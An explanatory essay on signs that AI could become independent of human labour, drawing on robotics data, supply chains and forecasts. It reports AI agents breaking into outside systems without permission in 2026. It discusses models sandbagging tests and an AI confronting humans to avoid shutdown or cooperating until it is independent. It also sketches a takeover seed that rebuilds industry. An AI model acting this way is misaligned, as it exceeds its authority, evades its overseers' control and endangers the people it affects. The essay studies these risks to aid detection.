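Meta is trying to automate repairs. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on network cables at its site in Altoona, Iowa. It is also testing a Kinova arm that cuts and restores power to servers. At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots reseat components, pulling them out and pushing them back in to restore the connection. The simplest device presses a computer's power button.

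The Watney robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots cannot yet do the intensive cabling needed for Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of machines that run advanced AI. Other robots, which track inventory, have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor, and their cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. ServerNews' *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026), a Russian account of the same investigation, adds that a person has to open doors for the robots and steer them remotely between buildings. Workers complained about the time the robots spent charging.

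One worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Other outlets changed the estimate when they repeated it. In TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, an employee warns that robots could soon replace 80% of the human roles. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, says the tasks in question make up 80% of many workers' days. Anyone following the news for signs of AI independence would have had to read the original wording to learn that the figure was one person's guess about some jobs, and that it assumed the success of a system that does not yet work well.

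Even if the guess is right, people would still have to do the remaining 20% of the work at the site, and Meta could use the time saved to look after five times as many machines with the same staff. Meta's spokesman Francis Brennan said of the country's infrastructure boom that "we need more workers, not fewer".

Meta's trials are the most detailed public evidence on robot repair, and they suggest that it is at an early stage. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution". She has a commercial interest in the subject, but nothing in the reports contradicts her. ServerNews reports that Hyperscale Data, an American company, plans to put 143 humanoid robots from the Chinese firm Agibot into its Michigan data centre, and that the first 30 will train there alongside people. This is a company announcement,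 and there are no results yet.

The hardware may also change to suit the robots. Nvidia's racks are becoming more integrated and need less manual assembly, and SoftBank has proposed racks without cables that machines could service. If designs like these spread, robots might take over repairs without becoming much more dexterous. An observer who watched only the robots would then underestimate how close unattended repair was.

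### Few people on site

Staff numbers are the easiest sign for outsiders to see, because companies announce them when they ask towns for permission to build. Data centres have few staff, and some of the power plants that supply them need even fewer. The power plant figures below are typical for the United States.

| Facility | Permanent staff |
|---|---|
| AI data centre, usual range | 15–300 |
| Meta's Hyperion data centre, Louisiana (expected) | 1,000 |
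| Western Downs data centre, Queensland (promoters' figure) | 1,400 |
| Large solar farm | often nobody on site |
| Modern gas power station | about 20–40 |
| Nuclear power station | about 500–800 |

The data centre figures come from Information Age, which takes the usual range from an analysis by the firm DCGeeks. DCGeeks also found one permanent job for every US$33 million invested in a large, efficient site. Hyperion, at US$50 billion, would have one for every US$50 million. The promoters of Western Downs claim twice as many jobs as the DCGeeks benchmark would give, plus 2,100 indirect jobs for cleaners, gardeners and others. The sites would do similar work, so most of the difference probably comes from what each company counted and what it wanted the public to hear.

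Staffing levels are a poor guide to how close a power plant is to running without people. A solar farm needs few staff because it has few moving parts, while a nuclear plant needs guards, radiation specialists and licensed operators, many of them because regulations require it. A gas plant with 30 employees still depends on outside workers, since its owners usually hire the turbine's manufacturer for major overhauls. A staff count taken in an ordinary week would also miss the several hundred extra workers, sometimes more than a thousand, that a nuclear plant brings in to refuel every 18 to 24 months.

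Staffing can also make AI look more dependent on humans than it is. Julie Toth, an economist at the Australian research body CEDA, told Information Age that data centres would always need some human supervision because of dangers such as the diesel they store for backup generators. If she is right, a site might keep staff for safety long after machines could do all the technical work.

Low staffing also has a long history. In 2011 the internet company AOL announced a data centre with no permanent staff, and operators have run small hydroelectric stations from distant control rooms for much longer. In both cases people did the work remotely or came when something broke. A site's headcount leaves out these people and the factory workers who made the replacement parts.

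Remote human work is the hardest to detect, because a remotely controlled machine can look exactly like an autonomous one. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and journalists soon reported that people had been controlling much of this remotely. A person could control a data centre robot in the same way, and a visitor who watched it swap a cable would not know, though the company would, since it pays the operators.

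Dependence on humans sometimes becomes visible when a network connection fails. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance at Facebook (now Meta) cut the links between the company's data centres. Engineers could not repair the fault remotely because their tools relied on the same network. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down, and its services were unavailable for about six hours.

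## Signs that AI can design and build more of what it runs on

When an AI system replaces a failed chip, it uses up a chip that someone else made. To expand without people, AI systems would have to design new equipment and make it from raw materials. In 2026, AI is doing a growing share of the design, but people still work at every stage of manufacturing.

### Design work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research is done by its own model, Claude. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the true share is lower if those models overrate the part AI plays. The index also covers only one company's research, so it could reach 100% while people still made every chip that Claude ran on.

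In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he argues mostly from public test results. One test measures how much a model can speed up a small training program. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. In another test, AI agents try to improve small language models by training them further. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

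Clark concedes that AI cannot yet produce radical new ideas, though he thinks progress in AI has seldom needed them. He uses "successor" to mean a new model, which would train on existing chips. He also expects slow physical work to hold back the rest as AI speeds up digital work.

### From quartz to power plants

Without the map of the whole chain that Cotra asked for, the evidence has to come from individual companies and sites.

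The mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply much of the world's high-purity quartz, which wafer makers use mainly for the crucibles they melt silicon in. Driverless mining is well established for other minerals. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. People still plan the pits, set the explosives and repair the trucks. When a hurricane flooded Spruce Pine in September 2024, production stopped for weeks while people restored power and roads.

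Next, a furnace grows molten silicon into a single large crystal, and saws cut the crystal into wafers. Computers control the furnace, but people load it, clean it and intervene when the crystal develops a fault.

Lithography machines are probably the least automated product in the chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones that print the finest patterns. It ships a few dozen of these a year, too few to justify an automated assembly line. ASML has said its newest type travels in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to install.

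The chip factories that use these machines are highly automated. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed pods of wafers between machines, and software chooses the route. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. Many of them maintain the machines, trace defects and improve the process. After an earthquake in April 2024, TSMC evacuated some factories, and more than 70% of its machines had recovered within ten hours. A factory without technicians might have taken much longer to recover.

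Building servers takes less expertise but a lot of handwork. Machines place the components on circuit boards, and people do much of the final assembly, especially the cabling. One of Nvidia's large racks uses about 5,000 copper cables just to connect its GPUs to each other.

Making and installing power equipment is less automated than making chips. Workers wind the coils of large transformers mostly by hand, because customers order the transformers to their own specifications. At solar farms, robots can now drive posts into the ground and lift panels into place, but crews work alongside them.

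### Robots that build robots

A few factories run for long periods with nobody inside. The best known is the plant near Lake Yamanaka that Fanuc was opening around 1981. By the early 2000s, Fanuc was reporting that robots there built about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. The Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it said could run around the clock with the lights off.

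Robots build robots at Fanuc's factory, though the evidence comes from the company itself. The factory is still far from self-sufficient, because people elsewhere made the chips, bearings and metal that went into the robots. People also came back after 30 days to maintain the machines and restock supplies. It would be a sign of real progress if the factory ran unattended for a year, or if its suppliers ran unattended too.

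Both factories also repeat the same steps many thousands of times. Building ASML's machines involves far less repetition, so more unattended phone factories would be weak evidence that anyone was close to automating the production of lithography machines.

### How many robots there are

Industrial robots, most of which are mechanical arms fixed in place, are the easiest to count. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the stock grew 9% in 2025, to 5 million, and had more than doubled in seven years. At that rate, it would take about eight years to double again. The previous doubling took six years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply. Robot numbers are therefore growing more slowly than before, and there is no sign yet that robots are speeding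 up their own production.

Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use grew by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 must have been retired. If all the people left, robot factories would still have to make almost a third as many robots as they do now to keep the number in use steady.

Humanoid robots are far less common, and analysts disagree about how many there are. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments, according to *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026). *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives more than 22,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments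 top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee that counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Even for a single Chinese manufacturer, AgiBot, one firm counted 8,400 and another 9,700.

The first three counts do agree that shipments were about four or five times as high as a year earlier. The growth has continued. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, gives Counterpoint's latest figures as more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 so far in 2026.

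Most of these robots are not used in manufacturing. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and 13% were for manufacturing, which would be about 2,900 robots. Smart Analytics put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Both could be right if Smart Analytics counts a robot rented out for shows as commercial. In the third quarter, theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth, and factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage.

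In its first count of humanoids, the International Federation of Robotics found about 7,000 sales in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a Xinhua news agency figure of 14,400 shipped that year by Chinese makers alone. The Federation leaves out consumer and military robots, which may explain part of the gap. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said carmakers were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

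### Could robots double in a year?

Forethought used two methods to estimate how fast robots could multiply if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies, with hardware no better than today's. Its estimate, which it calls rough, is about a year.

The first method estimates how long factories would take to produce as much capital as they already have. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake), which implies about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less.

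In the replacement model, these figures give a p of 48% a year before any help from AI. If 10% of the equipment failed each year, the stock would double in about 1.8 years, so the arithmetic holds up. The estimate is more doubtful because it uses manufacturers' value added, which excludes the materials and electricity they buy. The mines and power plants that supply these would have to double too, and they need far more equipment for each dollar of output. The method also counts all manufacturing, although a cheese factory could not easily switch to making motors.

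The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and Forethought doubles that because AI would direct the robot as well as the best workers direct themselves. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because robots multiplying at that speed would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones. It then shortens the time to about a year, because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making robots today.

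The result depends heavily on the assumption that robots are twice as productive per hour as an average worker. The table varies only that number and leaves out Forethought's later adjustments.

| Output per hour, compared with an average worker | Value of a year's work | Time to earn $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much (Forethought) | $240,000 | 5 months |
| The same | $120,000 | 10 months |
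| A quarter as much | $30,000 | 3 years 4 months |

Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. Its main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". It notes that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. People made those products, so their growth shows that industry can expand this quickly, but not that it could do so without people.

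If robots did start to multiply on their own, the pace would probably increase, because products get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects between one and five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three would take six months each and the following three would take three months each, so after a little more than five years there would be 512 times as many robots. At the old rate of six years per doubling, the same growth would take 54 years.

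Rapid growth could also come before independence. Forethought expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and phones, and guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects something similar. In Rodriguez's account of his view, superintelligent AI might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Factories would then go up at record speed while AI still needed people to build them.

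### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagreed about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, as she believes it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make the robots that factories are already producing useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which the human hand's many touch sensors help it apply. Collier, the interviewer, suggested that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors. Self-driving cars, for example, use lidar, which measures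 distances with laser light, to compensate for cameras that see less well than eyes.

Lee gives at least as much weight to durability. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor had worn out. Forethought's second method has no term for such repairs. A robot that does $240,000 of work a year does about $4,600 a week, so if it broke down every week, each repair would have to cost less than $4,600 for the robot to contribute anything to building another. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* also lists maintenance costs and durability among the standards that humanoids must meet in factories. The shipment counts do not include how long the robots last.

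They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the expertise that workers have but have never written down. TSMC's first factory in Arizona provides some evidence. In 2023 the company postponed production there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people skilled at installing the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the share of the factory's chips that worked was reportedly at least as high as at comparable factories in Taiwan. TSMC needed experienced people to transfer the knowledge, which supports Lee, but it did so within a few years because it had a strong reason to.

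Lee doubts that chip companies have an equally strong reason to automate their remaining staff. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and people are there to fix them. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. She thinks automation would be worthwhile because it would let companies build more factories, even if each one ran no faster. She is probably right about the incentive, but Lee thinks the tasks left for people are the hardest ones.

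Both named signs that would change their minds. Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids factories make, and how much of the production chain machines take over. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch the number, ability, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He calls them "a canary in the coal mine", because specialised robots usually leave the last 1% of a job to a person. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies made humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people would remain essential. A rapid increase in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong.

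By that test, the shipments of 2026 count somewhat against Lee. Smart Analytics expects output to grow from about 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, and Bank of America expects growth from 90,000 to 1.2 million. If output kept growing at those rates after 2030, factories would be making 100 million humanoids a year by about 2040 on the first forecast and 2037 on the second. Lee guessed that going from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. But he does not think such a prototype exists yet, and few of the humanoids shipped so far do factory work.

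There is less evidence about hands. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, an AgiBot spinoff, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September, so well under half of them could have had a pair. AgiLink says its newest hand has touch sensors over its whole surface. That would address one of Lee's objections, but nobody has published an independent test of whether the hand can do a technician's work.

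### Could a small seed rebuild industry?

The signs so far all come from large industries, but some people who worry about an AI takeover think that AI could start again from almost nothing. Suppose everyone died and left one AI, as capable as a brilliant engineer, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots could collect chips and panels from houses and data centres and build more robots from salvaged parts. Every chip with power could run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean.

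The usual reply is that chips and robots depend on long supply chains and would fail within weeks or months without them. Power grids would probably collapse within days, but that would not stop the AI in this scenario, which has its own solar panel. The reply is stronger for robots, since today's robots break down often and people repair them.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Let b be the number of robots that each working robot builds or restores in a year, and d the rate at which robots fail for good. The population can last only if b is greater than d. Even then it might die out through bad luck early on. If it starts with n robots that fail at random, the chance of that is

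(d ÷ b)ⁿ

Suppose that each robot builds or restores an average of b = 1.5 others before it fails. A population of two robots would die out 44% of the time, and a population of twenty 0.03% of the time. If b were less than one, the population would eventually die out whatever its starting size. Nobody has measured b for robots working without people, so neither side can settle the dispute. Salvage makes b easier to raise, because a robot can replace an elbow motor with one from a scrapped robot instead of making a new one.

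Salvage would run out eventually, and the AI would then have to make chips. It would not need to copy today's industry, which aims for low cost and not for simplicity. In place of ASML's machines it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, using equipment that is much easier to build but extremely slow. The time to draw one layer of a chip is

t = D × A ÷ I

where D is the electric charge needed per square centimetre, A the area to draw, and I the current in the beam. Typical values would be 100 microcoulombs for D and 10 nanoamps for I. On a large chip of 8 square centimetres, the beam might have to draw 30% of the surface, so A would be 2.4. Each layer would then take 6.7 hours. A chip with 70 such layers would take about 19 days, so one machine could draw about 19 chips a year. No company would accept that, but an AI with no competitors and decades to spare might. It would still need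 pure silicon, gases and chemicals, each with a supply chain of its own.

The claim that AI needs long supply chains is therefore convincing for the first months but weaker over decades, provided the robots can keep each other working. A seed of twenty humanoid robots would also barely show up in the figures that Cotra and Lee want to watch, because at the 2026 rate the world's factories ship that many about every three and a half hours.

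### Machines too small to count

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Highly capable AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratories until they had developed microscopic, partly biological machines that copied themselves. The ones she imagines in Planned Obsolescence would do so within hours. Lee does not rule out such machines, but he thinks they could take decades to develop. Forethought also expects very small machines to come eventually, after robot factories, because smaller things are quicker to build. Some bacteria double within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks.

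Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself from common materials, but not that anyone could make such a machine run an AI model or build a power plant. Forethought acknowledges that the simplest organisms may be too limited to develop into complex machinery, so it also considers animals with brains.

If machines like this did exist, most of the signs in the robot industry would be missing. They would not need lithography machines or chip factories, and no firm would count their shipments. They could also spread very fast, since a single gram that doubled every day would weigh about a tonne after 20 days and a million tonnes after 40. The laboratory work beforehand would take much longer, and people or robots would have to do it with equipment and chemicals supplied by others. The orders and deliveries would leave records, but these might look much like the records of any other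 biology laboratory.

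## Why the change could be gradual or go unnoticed

Microscopic machines would bypass almost everything observers can count today. But AI could also stop depending on humans through ordinary robots and factories without anyone knowing exactly when. The change might be too gradual to have a date, or it might happen on a particular day without anyone noticing at the time. These possibilities are separate, since people noticed the slow spread of electric cars, but an owner may not discover a burglary that took minutes until weeks later.

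### One job at a time

No single organisation runs the whole supply chain that AI depends on. A mining company buys driverless trucks because few drivers want to live near the pit. A grid company automates part of its control room to save money, and a chip factory buys robots to do the work of technicians it cannot hire. Each decision concerns one firm, often in one country, and the managers who make it need not know what other firms have done.

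Forethought expects physical work to pass to machines gradually. People and specialised robots now share the work, and people direct it. AI would take over directing the work first. As robots improved, people would do a shrinking share of the physical work, until they kept only the jobs at which they still had a large advantage. Eventually robots would outperform the best manual workers at everything.

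In a footnote to her January post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she expects an ambiguous period along the way. AI would do most of the research and there would be many robots, but people would still do some tasks here and there. Nobody would be sure whether a self-sufficient AI population existed, because nobody would know how hard the remaining people were to replace. Counting them would not settle the question. For example, twelve people at a mine might clear the conveyor belt when rocks jam it. If they left, the robots might learn the job within a week, or the mine might stop for good, and the owner would have no evidence about which would happen.

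A simple calculation gives some idea of how long such a period could last. Suppose the chain has N indispensable tasks, and each has the same probability F of being within the machines' ability, independently of the others. The chance that the machines can do all of them is

F^N

| Chance that machines can do a given task (F) | Chance that they can do all of 100 tasks | Chance that they can do all of 1,000 tasks |
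|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Average automation rises smoothly here, while the chance that AI no longer depends on humans stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. If the share of tasks that machines still can't do halved every year, that chance would go from 10% to 90% in about four and a half years. With a longer chain of tasks, the climb would start later but take just as long. An observer who knew the average exactly but couldn't check every task would be unsure throughout those years.

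The halving time is hard to know. In his interview with Cotra, Lee said that the software of Waymo, a self-driving car company, already handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* describes a similar decline in dependence for a machine industry in space. At first the industry would get bulk materials locally and import precision components, specialised tools and spare parts from Earth. Later it would make more of these itself. The paper suggests that much better robotics might make this possible over several decades to a century.

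The paper also gives a reason why an AI with long-term goals might prefer to go slowly. It builds on a model in which people may shut the AI down in any period, and the AI can pay a one-time cost to end that risk by confronting them. In a simple version, let r be what the AI gains in each period, γ the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before, and q the chance of a shutdown in each period. If the AI stays under human control, it can expect a total of

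r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − q))

Suppose an AI receives a reward r in each period, discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period, and has a probability q of being shut down in each period. Its expected total reward is r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − q)), or r ÷ (1 − γ) with no risk of shutdown. Confrontation is worthwhile for the AI only if the difference between these totals is greater than what it expects to lose by confronting humans. If r is 1 and γ is 0.99, the difference is 83 when q is 5%, 50 when q is 1%, and 9 when q is 0.1%.

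An AI that came to rely less on equipment under human control would be harder to shut down, so it would have less to gain from a fight. Fighting early would also cut off supplies it still needed. If this is right, a calculating AI would cooperate for years while its dependence declined, and no dramatic incident would mark the point when it ended.

No data support this argument. It also assumes that people would keep cooperating as their hold over AI weakened, though the paper concedes that they may be unable to promise this credibly. The argument counts somewhat against the idea that the change would go unnoticed, since the paper predicts that a cooperative period would be easier to observe than a hostile one. People might see the decline clearly and still be unable to tell when it ended.

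### How the last gap could close quickly

The change could begin gradually and still end abruptly. In the replacement model, the rate at which machines can renew themselves without people jumps when the scarcest input stops being scarce. Software could cause such a jump, because companies can update machines they have already sold, as Tesla did in October 2015 when it sent its Autopilot steering feature to customers' cars over the internet. If robots already working in mines and power stations had good enough bodies and lacked only the judgement for the odd jobs that people still did, one update might give it to all of them overnight.

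The calculation above also assumes that each task is a separate problem, which Cotra doubts. In the interview with Lee, she compared physical work with mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions came within reach at around the same time, because companies trained AI on a very broad range of material. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder physical tasks in much the same way. If AI became able to do the last hundred tasks at around the same time, the ambiguous period could shrink from years to the time between two software releases.

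Lee, by contrast, expects specialised machines to keep leaving the last few percent of each job to people, because that would be cheaper than automating it. A software update would make little difference to what a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can do, even if the arm could understand more.

A single software update today could replace only a small share of the people AI depends on. Manufacturers shipped about 38,000 humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. If they had perfect software and worked day and night, those robots would do the work of about 115,000 people. That is about 1% of the ten million people AI would need at the low end of Cotra's guess. At the 1.2 million humanoids a year that Bank of America forecasts for 2030, factories would need almost three years to make enough to replace ten million people, assuming that none broke down and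 all were in the right places.

The change could end suddenly only if there were already a large stock of capable robots, which would take years to build. The arguments for gradual and sudden change are probably both right about different parts of the process. The warning sign for a sudden end would be a large number of physically capable robots with poor judgement.

Even if AI's dependence on humans ended suddenly, the change might not be detectable. The Soviet explosion in 1949 was sudden, but it also threw debris into the wind. A software update has a release date, but its developer might not know that it had given robots the last abilities they needed to replace human workers, and the robots might not do those workers' jobs until somebody asked them to.

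### Nobody has a reason to check

Cotra pointed out that no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it, so AI could become adequate for the work without anyone noticing. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that coding agents can already run for a long time, start and instruct other agents, and leave notes for one another.

For research, though, a company could find out without dismissing anyone. It could give the agents 1% of its chips for a few months, keep its staff from working with them, and compare the results with those of a human team using the same number of chips. This would be cheap compared with training a large model, and the answer would be commercially valuable. OpenAI already runs a small version of this trial by publishing how often its agents finish research tasks without help. Cotra guesses that parity will come about two years after adequacy, and a company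 close to parity would have had strong reasons to run the trial. So the change in AI research might go unnoticed for months, or perhaps a year or two, but probably not for much longer.

Physical production is harder to test. Nobody can set aside 1% of an electricity grid and ban people from it, and no chip maker has a spare factory to use for a test. The test would also have to cover every sector at once, since each depends on supplies from the others. No company or government has the authority to order such a test, and nobody would want it.

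Strikes, storms and epidemics provide partial evidence, because the way firms respond when people can't come to work can show whom they think they need. In the spring of 2020, New York's electricity grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site so that they would not catch Covid. A company that took no such precaution in the next epidemic might have stopped needing those staff, or might have accepted the risk. The evidence would also cover only a few weeks of operation, during which people elsewhere would still be making the spare parts.

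### Private records and tests that models recognise

Much of the evidence about automation is in the records of private companies, which have ordinary reasons not to publish it. A company would want to hide a cheaper way of maintaining servers from its competitors, and one that promised a town a thousand jobs will be reluctant to announce that it needs two hundred. Even if one firm published everything, its records would cover only its own part of the supply chain. The overall level of automation could therefore go unnoticed without anyone concealing it, because nobody would have calculated it.

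Secrets of this kind usually leak. The public knows about the repair robots in Meta's data centres because current and former workers talked to a journalist. Robot makers also advertise their sales, and companies tell investors how much labour they have saved. Firms might hide one unstaffed building for a while, but not the loss of millions of jobs. However, as a site gets closer to running without staff, fewer people are there to notice and tell anyone, so leaks become less likely when they matter most.

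Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have reported that advanced models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and that some models behave differently when they think so. A model might therefore do worse on purpose in a test of whether it could run a power station alone, and observers would wrongly conclude that it still needed people. There is no public evidence that a model has hidden this particular ability.

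Models also misjudge whether they are in a test. In 2026, models from Anthropic broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, decided that a real website was part of the simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. If a model can mistake the real world for a test, its behaviour in a simulated power station may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real one, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

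A model's ability to recognize tests matters less once AI is doing the work. An owner can see whether a robot has replaced an electrical transformer, and one who pays for repairs will switch to a competitor's model if too many fail. So a model that hid its abilities would have to hide them from its customers too, at least in the jobs they had given it. Test recognition is a more serious problem for abilities that nobody is using. If people still do the last few jobs, tests may be the only evidence that AI could do them.

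### How long it took to notice in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission. These incidents show how long developers and governments take to notice that AI has done something unexpected, though none involved independence from human labour.

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message about 36 hours later, and the Prime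 Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

That is about three months in total, and OpenAI knew for the last two-fifths of that time. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

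Anthropic's earliest breaches dated back to April, but the company began looking for them on 23 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. For about three days, OpenAI had treated itself as a possible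 victim of its own agents' attack.

The table compares these lags with the one in 1949. It counts the Hugging Face lag from the peak of the attack, 11 to 13 July, and allows for any date in April for Anthropic.

| Event | Days until the government or developer knew | Days until the public learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet bomb, 1949 | 5 (first alert), about 22 (firm conclusion) | 25 |
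| Attack on Hugging Face | 7–9 | 8–10 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 85–114 | 91–120 |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | up to 54 | 97 |

American officials learned of the secret test of the first Soviet bomb faster than OpenAI learned what its agent had done on the internet. The Americans had spent two years preparing to look for a bomb. Anthropic found its breaches within a day or so of looking, so the delay in finding them had little to do with how hard they were to find.

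The discoveries were also connected. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing past incidents for the same reason, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other lags might have been much longer. The table also covers only breaches that somebody found, and OpenAI may find older ones as it reviews its agents' tests back to November 2025.

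Lags of this kind can shrink quickly. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in testing connects to the internet without authorisation. It then reported another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

This is encouraging for detecting break-ins, but it only partly applies to detecting independence from human labour. Engineers can write an alarm for a break-in because it violates a rule, whereas a mine that no longer needs its last crew violates none. Software agents also leave a written record of everything they do, which is why two companies could search months of past behaviour. Mines and power stations keep records of what people did, but not of whether machines could have done it instead.

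A lag matters more when change is faster. If robots were doubling every year, as in Forethought's estimate for today's technology, a three-month lag would mean about 19% more robots by the time anyone knew. If they were doubling every six weeks, as a rat population can, there would be about four and a half times as many. A lag like Australia's would be tolerable early in such a process but dangerous later, when growth is faster.

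### What is too big to hide

The strongest reason to think someone would notice is the size of the industry behind AI. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, according to Forethought, though very ambitious projects have finished in less than a year. During construction, thousands of people work on the site, lorries deliver materials, and someone has to connect the power. Satellites photograph the excavation, and customs offices record imported machinery. ASML's most advanced lithography machines are especially easy to track because there are so few. An AI that tried to build its own chip industry in secret would have to hide all this or do without it.

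A chip factory is large enough to see in satellite images, but the images do not show whether technicians or robots maintain the machines. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in 2026, when they could see vehicles at a tunnel entrance in satellite images of Iran but could not tell what the vehicles were for.

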